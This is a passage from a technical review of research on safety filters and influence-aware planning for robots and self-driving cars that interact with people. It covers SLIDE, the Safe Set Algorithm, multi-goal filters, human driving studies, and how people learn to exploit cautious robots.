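| Moments in the test data | Share of moments | Bound with marginal forecast | Bound with conditional forecast |
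|---|---|---|---|
| Human is switching targets | 18% | 47% | 41% |
| All others | 82% | 37% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | 39% | 16% |

Most of the reduction comes when the human is not switching objects. The robot's plan shows which object it will take, so it probably helps predict which one the human will keep. The conditional bound is more than three times as large when the human is switching.

The robot most needs a wide bound during switches. The conditional forecast, which uses the robot's plan, had an average position error at the end of its one-second horizon of 0.30 during switches and 0.04 otherwise, in the paper's units. The marginal forecast, which doesn't use the plan, had errors of 0.40 and 0.07. Knowing the plan made the forecast more accurate in both situations, but switches were still hard to predict, so the bound widened during them.

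### Why the Safe Set Algorithm did badly

The Safe Set Algorithm was the only safety layer in the comparison that often collided, with a collision rate of 19.1%. It ignores influence, but the way it works suggests a different explanation for the collisions.

Changliu Liu, who later co-wrote the SLIDE paper, and Masayoshi Tomizuka proposed the algorithm in 2014. It replaces the calculation of an unsafe set with a formula called a *safety index*. Pandya, Wei and Liu (2023), in *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction*, use

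φ = d_min² − d² − k·ḋ,

where d is the distance between the robot and the person, ḋ is the rate at which that distance grows, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and k is a positive constant. The index rises as the two get closer or approach each other faster. Once φ reaches zero, the filter limits how fast it may change. This limit has the form L·u ≤ S, where u is the robot's control, L shows how the control affects the index, and S depends on how the person is moving. The filter then picks the permitted control closest to the one the robot wanted.

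Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot approaches a motionless person at 2 m/s. It must stay 1 m away and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². The filter activates at a distance of √(1 + 2k) metres. To stop φ from rising further, the robot must then brake at 2dv/k, where v is its speed.

| k | Filter steps in at | Braking it requires | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 m | 6.9 m/s² | robot brakes as hard as it can and stops 0.7 m away |
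| 9 | 4.4 m | 1.9 m/s² | robot stays at least 1 m away but slows to 0.33 m/s by the time it is 2 m away |

With k = 1, the filter requires braking that the robot can't deliver, and the robot ends up too close. With k = 9, the required braking is feasible, but the robot slows down long before it needs to. A poorly chosen index can therefore cause both collisions and time-outs.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires that some control within the robot's limits can always lower the index. The first setting breaks this condition. Pandya and colleagues tuned their index by hand and report that it did not always satisfy the arm's limits. They expect a properly constructed index to bring the algorithm close to the worst-case controller, though without that controller's learned ability to reach objects. The collision rate of this baseline, renamed "SSA-Basic"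 in the published 2025 version of their paper, is therefore evidence about a badly tuned filter and doesn't show much about the effect of ignoring influence.

### Guarding against more than one intention

Pandya, Wei and Liu also extended the Safe Set Algorithm to a person who might be heading for any of several goals. Their filter requires that

Σ P(θ) · C(θ) ≥ 1 − ε, summed over the possible goals θ,

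where P(θ) is the probability of a goal, C(θ) is the share of the person's possible movements towards it that the filter covers, and ε is now the acceptable risk. Suppose one goal has a probability of 90%, the other 10%, and the designer wants 97% coverage. Guarding against only the likelier goal can never provide more than 90%. Covering 99% of movements towards the first goal and 79% of those towards the second provides exactly 97%.

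In tests of the filters, a simulated robot kept driving at the person, so keeping the two 1 m apart depended almost entirely on the filter.

| What the filter guards against | Time at a safe distance | Share of controls still permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 21.8% | 100% |
| Likeliest goal only | 90.9% | 36% |
| Every goal, with the same margin | 98.1% | 18% |
| Every goal, with margins chosen as above | 97.3% | 23% |

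In 25 s runs, the filter that guarded against only the most likely goal left the robot too close to the person for about 2.3 s on average, compared with 0.7 s for the filter with chosen margins. In one run, the person started towards a second goal while the robot still assigned a higher probability to the first. By the time the robot updated its estimate, it could no longer keep its distance. SLIDE's union of modes guards against the same mistake.

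The choice made much less difference when the robot was driving to its own goals. With any of the three filters, the robot kept a safe distance at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 95% without a filter. Guarding against every goal with the same margin reduced the number of goals the robot reached per run from 11.3 to 9.9, while choosing the margins reduced it only to 10.7.

### A stubborn partner and a pursuing one

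Pandya and colleagues then paired SLIDE with partners that did not behave like the simulated human in its training data. The stubborn partner never changes its target, while the pursuing partner always heads for the object it predicts the robot is targeting.

| Partner | Collided | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the robot's type of object, as in training | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
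| Stubborn | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| Pursuing | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

The stubborn partner made no measurable difference to safety, but the pursuing partner doubled the collision rate, from 19 collisions to 38. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred such comparisons.

The coverage condition can explain both results, because an action can lie inside the bound even if the forecast gives it a low probability. A stubborn partner doesn't switch, and most of the time the human in the training data didn't either. Some mode of the forecast therefore probably includes not switching, even when the robot's plan makes a switch more likely, and the robot has learned to keep a way out for that case. In one trial, SLIDE tried to get the stubborn human to switch, then backed off after a few time steps and took a different bottle.

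The pursuing partner does the opposite of what the human in the data did. When the robot reaches for a bottle, the forecast assigns more probability to the mugs, but the partner turns to the bottle. That action can fall outside the bound, where the robot has not learned a safe response. Pandya and colleagues give the same explanation. Counting how often each partner left the bound would test this explanation directly.

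The task also made a stubborn partner fairly harmless. Even the ordinary simulated human changes its target only when the robot seems to want the same type of object. If the robot's first choice were random, this would happen in about half the trials, and in the rest a stubborn partner would behave just like the ordinary one. In a conflict, the robot had three other objects to choose from. A car that has edged into a junction may not have such an easy alternative.

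The pursuing partner only chases the robot's target. An adversary trained to cause collisions would be more dangerous, because it would choose whichever torques did the most harm. The SLIDE paper doesn't report how the worst-case and marginal controllers did with the pursuing partner. An exact worst-case controller would still avoid collisions from any safe starting state, but a learned one might not.

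### The controller that appears only in the figure

The opening figure of the SLIDE paper shows a stubborn human colliding with a robot that relies too heavily on a model of its own influence. The published version labels it "Influence-Only Controller". The tables in the preprint and the published version don't include such a controller, so the experiments don't measure how often it would crash. Evidence that this kind of overconfidence causes collisions comes from other work, including the near-collisions of Rhinehart and colleagues' overconfident planner and the crashes of Tian and colleagues' filter without its confidence check.

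Pandya and colleagues could have measured it by raising ε until only the most likely mode remained and repeating the test with the stubborn partner. If their explanation is right, the collision rate should rise.

The figure also shows a safety layer that ignores influence. It keeps the robot safe but stops it from reaching its object. The effect is milder in the table, where the two reach-avoid controllers that ignored influence reached an object in 97% and 98% of trials. The Safe Set Algorithm often failed to reach one and was also not safe.

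### When the robot leaves its own plan

The forecast is conditional on a plan that the robot doesn't have to follow. In training, the plan comes from a simple planner that heads for the nearest object, while the learned network chooses the actual torques. If the nearest object is a mug and the network reaches for a bottle, the control bound describes how a human would respond to a robot reaching for the mug.

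The mismatch is likely to occur when the robot abandons an attempt to influence its partner, which is when it needs a way out. It may not last long, because SLIDE makes a new forecast at every step and the nearest object may change as the arm moves. In traffic, a driver who would brake for a car that keeps pulling out might accelerate around one that stops halfway. A bound that assumes the car pulls out might not cover that acceleration. A safer design could require the bound to cover the partner's likely responses to both the original plan and the retreat. The SLIDE experiments don't separate collisions that happened after the robot left its plan from other collisions.

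Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case controller when the forecasts start to fail. This would help with a pursuing partner only if the switch came early enough. In the corridor example, a robot 3 m from its doorway with a person 4 m away was safe if the person could only walk, but already in the unsafe set if the person could run. A worst-case controller that took over at that point could not guarantee an escape. To keep this fallback available, SLIDE would have to stay in states that the worst-case controller can handle, and it would lose some of its speed.

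### An earlier test with people

The SLIDE experiments used no real people or physical arms. In an earlier study, *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked people to move an avatar with their hand and collect diamonds alongside an on-screen robot without colliding with it. They recruited 22 people and analysed data from 21.

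The study's "proactive" robot can lead or follow. If the person seems to have chosen a target, the robot picks one that is unlikely to change the person's mind. If none of the targets explains the person's movements well, the robot treats the person as undecided and leads by picking the target that should give the shortest total distance for both. Tian and colleagues' filter responds to much the same signal, low confidence in the model, by guarding against more of the person's possible actions. Leading may be reasonable when both sides know all the targets, as they did in the proactive robot's study, but a distracted person could also look undecided.

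The table gives the average number of targets that each team reached, in 30-second games with simulated partners and 45-second games with people.

| Robot | Stubborn simulated partner | Yielding simulated partner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest target and ignores the partner | 3.2 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| Avoids the partner's likely target | 6.4 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Proactive | 8.6 | 6.4 | 17.1 |

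The robot that ignored its partner did best with a partner who yielded and worst with one who didn't. With human participants, the three robots performed in the same order as with the yielding partner, and the differences between them were statistically significant. However, when the 21 participants ranked the robots by preference, ten put the proactive robot first and only four chose the one that ignored them.

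The researchers counted 13 collisions in 37,800 time steps, which they report as 99.96% safety. Those steps cover 63 minutes of play, so a collision happened about once every five minutes. Nobody could get hurt in this game, so participants had less reason to be careful than they would around a moving robot arm.

### From movement to advice

Pandya's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), treats safety and influence as one control problem. It presents the filters for several intentions and the methods for influencing people as steps towards SLIDE. The thesis covers only single interactions and leaves repeated ones to future work. Repetition could change the results considerably, because a person who learns that the robot always backs off has less reason to yield the next time.

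The thesis also extends the approach to language models, which influence people through words instead of movement. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, which covers this part in detail, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model as a safety filter. The filter estimates whether an action will lead to a crash later on and, if so, proposes another. They trained the warning and the recovery together, so that the filter would intervene while recovery was still possible. A comparison filter that judged only whether the next action would cause a crash often reacted too late, even when they paired it with a good recovery policy.

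When the new filter steered a simulated car itself, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. It still overestimated its ability to recover, identifying as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would fail.

In another test, the filter could only give advice, which it did when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. A second language model played the driver and decided how to respond. One version of the driver had no special instructions, and the other followed advice only if convinced that it was urgent.

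| Simulated driver | Failures without advice | Failures with advice | Share of time steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Must be convinced of the urgency | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

Pandya and colleagues gave the filter the correct action in advance, so this experiment tested only whether it could persuade the driver. With the reluctant driver, the filter learned to stress the danger and put the safe action in capital letters, yet more than half of the runs still failed. SLIDE's arm can withdraw when a person refuses to move, but the adviser cannot steer or brake, so it can prevent a crash only by influencing the driver.

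## Do people respond to robots as the models assume?

Most of the robots' partners in the experiments so far were computer programs that responded as their designers chose. Studies with people are smaller, but they can test whether real drivers react as the models predict, and whether they still do after meeting the same robot many times.

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed a virtual-reality study in which 50 licensed drivers met a simulated self-driving car at an intersection with yield signs. The car matched each driver's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and one imitated recorded human drivers. The counts below are totals across all the layouts.

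| Car's behaviour | Encounters | Human went first |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |
| Imitates human drivers | 200 | 58% |
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |

When drivers had the right of way over the car that never yielded, they gave way to it in 70 of 74 encounters. The car that always yielded still went first about a quarter of the time, presumably because the other driver was waiting too.

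For each type of car, Broaddus and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the driver's acceleration from the positions of both vehicles over three seconds, with a half-second reaction delay. In one layout, drivers braked when the yielding or imitating car was close in front of them, but accelerated when it was the car that never yielded, which would soon be out of the way. A single formula fitted to all three cars would have averaged these opposite reactions.

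### Drivers who pick a plan and keep it

Game-based planners often assume that a driver keeps adjusting the controls to get the best available outcome. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) tested this assumption with nine pairs of people, who viewed two merging lanes from above on a screen. Each person controlled only the accelerator and brake of one car. In all 11 starting arrangements, the cars would collide if neither driver changed speed. Each pair drove each arrangement ten times, for a total of 990 merges.

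The drivers chose a level of acceleration, held it until something made them reconsider, and then switched abruptly to another, rather than adjusting continuously. Siebinga and colleagues compare this to *satisficing*, which means choosing a plan that is good enough and keeping it until it no longer is. They advise caution in using game theory to predict drivers. Their result does not rule out every kind of optimisation, though, because someone who optimises only when reconsidering, or who dislikes moving the pedal, could drive the same way.

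For a robot edging into a junction, the evidence that a driver will yield could therefore arrive all at once, and late.

Who went first was easier to predict. In five of the arrangements, the same side went first in every trial, for every pair. According to the fitted model, if the speeds were equal, a driver on course to be 4 m ahead at the merge point went first about 99% of the time. If the cars were on course to arrive level, a driver who was 0.8 m/s faster went first less than 10% of the time, probably because the faster car started farther back. Researchers who label drivers "courteous" or "rude" from traffic recordings may therefore be measuring the cars' positions. A planner that infers a driver's character from one merge may make the same mistake.

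Although both drivers were human and were told to avoid a collision, 28 of the 990 merges ended in one. In a second paper, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) modelled these drivers without assuming they were rational. Each simulated driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will go, and uses these to estimate the risk of a collision. If the risk exceeds a personal threshold, the driver makes a new plan. If it stays low for long enough, the driver returns to their preferred speed.

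The model reproduced the abrupt changes in acceleration and had 29 collisions in 990 merges. That match is encouraging, but the researchers had set each driver's thresholds using data from the same people. The model also shows how a change of plan can mislead the other driver. In two runs, one driver accelerated, then changed strategy and braked when the other driver was already braking to make room. The first driver had to stop completely. When people made similar switches, they either changed speed less drastically or collided. A robot that begins to pull out and then backs off could confuse the other driver in the same way.

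### Real drivers and a leader-follower planner

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports a harder test of the planner that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2016. Twenty people, in pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and merged on a simulated highway. Each person drove 40 trials. The researchers told participants that their partner would always drive the other car, but the planner controlled it in half of the trials.

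Human drivers collided with each other 3 times and with the planner's car 11 times, or in about 1% and 3% of trials. Scarì and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. If each group had 400 trials, as their counts imply, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. They had changed the planner's vehicle model and retuned its reward function, so some of the collisions may have come from the tuning.

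Drivers spent significantly longer looking at the planner's car than at a human-driven one, and they felt safe less often. Thirteen of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of certain colours behaved differently, but didn't know that software was driving those cars. Five of the 13 took the initiative in response, for example by speeding up to get ahead, while seven became more cautious. A planner that uses one reward function for every driver can't predict both reactions.

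### When people learn the robot's habits

The same planning method can lose its effect on people who meet it repeatedly. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues had people share a simulated road with a car that planned as the leader and tried to slow them down. Each person met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another ten people drove with a wheel and pedals.

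At first, people often yielded to the robot car. By the last encounter, the online participants passed it significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where few had yielded at first. The ten drivers also got significantly farther along the road in all three settings. They had practised without the robot car until they scored well consistently, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain much of their change.

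People in the task had a strong reason to resist, because they earned points for progress and the car was designed to reduce it. People might tolerate ordinary merges for much longer if each delayed them by only half a second.

Sagheb and colleagues argue that the planner failed because its model of the human was fixed. In their alternative, the human has a current strategy z, such as driving defensively, and a set of rules q for changing that strategy:

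u_H = π(x, z)

next z = f(x, u_R, u_H, z, q)

next q = h(x, u_R, u_H, q)

The first line gives the human's action, and the second describes an immediate response, such as becoming defensive when a car merges in front. A fixed model uses only these two lines and treats q as constant. The third line lets the rules change, so someone who used to slow down for a merging car may start speeding up to block it. The robot cannot observe z or q, so it keeps a belief about both and plans over many encounters.

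An invented example shows why a driver's changing response can change the robot's choice. If the robot cuts in, it saves 3 s when the driver yields but loses 4 s when the driver doesn't and the robot has to back off. The driver has a 90% chance of yielding at first. That chance falls by 10 percentage points each time the robot cuts in and recovers by 10 points, up to 90%, each time the robot waits.

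| Over eight encounters | Chance of yielding at the last cut-in | Expected time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always cut in | 20% | −1.2 s |
| Cut in every other time | 90% | 9.2 s |

A robot with a fixed model would always cut in, because it would keep predicting that this saves 2.3 s. The example also assumes that the robot backs off safely. A robot that relied on its original 90% figure and did not back off would collide more and more often.

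Sagheb and colleagues compared their adaptive planner with the fixed model over 100 encounters with each simulated driver. The driver stopped yielding if the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and became cautious again after a crash. The adaptive planner had significantly fewer collisions, but its model already included both roles the driver could take.

In another test, 20 people met each of three controllers 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One controller used the fixed model, another added random noise to the fixed model's actions, and the third used the adaptive model. The adaptive controller slowed people down more than the others in both settings. It had fewer collisions than either at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy controller on the highway. Random movements alone were therefore not enough to keep people yielding.

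In another study, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a real drone. The drone spent significantly less time reversing to let people pass when it used a simplified version of the adaptive method than when it used the fixed model. The simplified method kept people unsure of the drone's priorities by varying how close they had to come before it gave way. With the fixed model, the drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the increase was not statistically significant.

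People also differ in how they adapt. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey describe how some partners copy the robot's last choice, some do the opposite and some ignore it. Their robot learns to recognise such patterns from repeated encounters, without a model of what the person wants. In studies where people played tag or built towers with the robot, it earned higher rewards than robots using earlier methods. But when Sagheb and colleagues simulated partners whose pattern changed, this kind of robot had to learn the new pattern before it could influence them again.

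### Influence at the expense of trust

Being hard to predict helped the adaptive car influence people, but it also made some people uncomfortable. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, try to control this trade-off. Their car estimates b, the driver's belief that the car will yield, from how the driver behaves and how closely the two cars have been interacting. It can then plan in one of two modes, which minimise different costs:

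influence: 0.8 (1 − H)² + 0.2 b²

trust: 0.9 H² + 0.1 (1 − b)²

H is the entropy of the driver's belief about whether the car will yield. It peaks at 1, when the driver thinks both outcomes are equally likely. In influence mode, the penalty is 0.39 if the driver is 90% sure that the car will yield and 0.05 if the driver is undecided. In trust mode, the penalties are 0.20 for the 90% sure driver and 0.93 for the undecided one, so the car favors plans that make its yielding obvious. In both modes, the planner rejects plans whose estimated risk is too high.

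Thirty people drove 20 merges in a row against each of three versions of the car. The third version switched to influence mode when fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded or its estimate of b was above 0.7. The ratings are medians out of 7.

| Version | Effect on the driver | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust mode | got farthest, and farther over time | 5 | 5 |
| Influence mode | held back throughout | 2 | 2 |
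| Switching | held back about as much as in influence mode | 3 | 4 |

Switching recovered some trust with no measurable loss of influence, but people still trusted a car that switched less than one that reliably yielded. None of these measures is a collision rate, and trust ratings are weak evidence of whether a car is safe.

Mun and colleagues also simulated a car that was assertive but predictable. It restrained simulated drivers no more than the yielding car did, so they conclude that influence depends on unpredictability rather than assertiveness. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become aggressive whenever it could confidently predict the car's actions, so the result largely follows from that assumption. By contrast, real drivers in Broaddus and colleagues' study nearly always gave way to a car that predictably never yielded.

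### When the robot always yields

In Mun and colleagues' study, people took increasing advantage of the car that made its yielding obvious. A simple version of the game of chicken explains why they might. Two road users reach a crossing together. Yielding costs either of them T, and a crash costs each of them C. If the robot goes with probability p, the person's expected costs are

go: p × C

yield: T

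Yielding is better for the person only if p, the probability that the robot goes, is greater than T/C, where T is how bad yielding is and C is how bad a crash is. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as yielding, the robot must go in more than one of every 1,000 such conflicts. If the robot always yields, p is zero, so the person can go without risking a crash and has no reason to wait.

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) model two players who repeatedly choose whether to slow down as they approach each other. A delay is a small loss for both players, and a crash is a large one. They conclude that if position is the only way to signal intent, the best strategy for both players must include some chance of a collision. They suggest adding other signals to reduce that chance.

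A robot could also deter people with something much less harmful than a crash, such as a delay. If yielding delays the person by 1 s, a one-in-ten chance of a delay longer than 10 s is enough to deter them from not yielding. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) tests a strategy of this kind in an online game, where a person and a self-driving car approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Participants earned more for crossing quickly. Even when the car was closer and had the right of way, a person could drive onto the bridge and force a cautious car to back off. The car either stayed cautious or punished the person, depending on how the person had behaved in earlier rounds. Sagheb and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that robots quickly lose their influence in repeated driving.

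People can also learn from a robot's safety features that they need not yield. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) describes a repeated game at a simulated T-junction, where a self-driving car makes an emergency stop if neither side gives way. The stop prevents a crash, but a driver who has seen it several times has less reason to yield.

Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* imagines that this could lead to gridlocked city centres, because pedestrians would know that every car will stop. The prediction is based on the game rather than on observations of real streets. Broaddus and colleagues cite observations of real self-driving cars that sometimes failed to yield when they should have, and sometimes failed to go when others yielded to them. These failures to coordinate don't establish whether people learn to exploit the cars.

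The simulator results may exaggerate how fast people learn, because participants met the same car dozens of times in one session and risked nothing by testing it. A commuter might meet a robotaxi once a day. But a whole fleet usually runs the same software, so drivers can apply what they learn from one car to the others.

### People who change their minds

A partner's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, studied a robot that helps someone cook and must detect when that person switches recipes. The robot keeps several hypotheses about which of the person's past actions still matter. If none of these fits any known recipe, it infers that the goal has changed. It then chooses actions useful for many recipes, which leaves the person to do the steps that reveal the new recipe.

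The evidence comes almost entirely from simulated cooks. Across 870 pairs of recipes, the robot identified the new goal sooner than it did with three earlier methods. In the one demonstration with a physical robot, a member of the research team switched from making a smoothie to making a parfait. The robot detected the change when the person put the yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, while the comparison method did not detect it until the final step.

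The robot took 2 to 5 s to choose each action, and the two partners took turns. That is acceptable in a kitchen where a wrong guess wastes an ingredient, but far too slow for a moving car when someone changes direction in front of it.

### A response model that goes out of date

A model of how people respond to a robot can be accurate at first and wrong within a month, partly because the robot's own behavior changes how people respond. Suppose drivers yield to a new robot in 90% of their first ten encounters and 50% of the next 20. An engineer who pools all 30 encounters would estimate a yield rate of 63%, and one who stopped collecting data after the first ten would still be using 90%.

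The danger depends on what the robot does when its partner doesn't yield. As in the left-turn example, a robot that turns only after seeing the driver yield can tolerate a much larger decline in yielding than one that turns regardless. Online confidence checks also help, but they work more slowly if the robot starts each encounter with an outdated belief.

If people learn to exploit a cautious robot, the immediate effect is mostly delay. The danger may come when engineers make the robot more assertive to reduce that delay. Drivers who have learned that self-driving cars always stop will keep going, while the new software is designed on the assumption that they will yield. Engineers would not find this problem in test results from before the update if those drivers had never met an assertive version. If engineers made the change gradually and kept the car as ready to stop as before, drivers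 would have time to learn the new behaviour and engineers would have time to measure their response.
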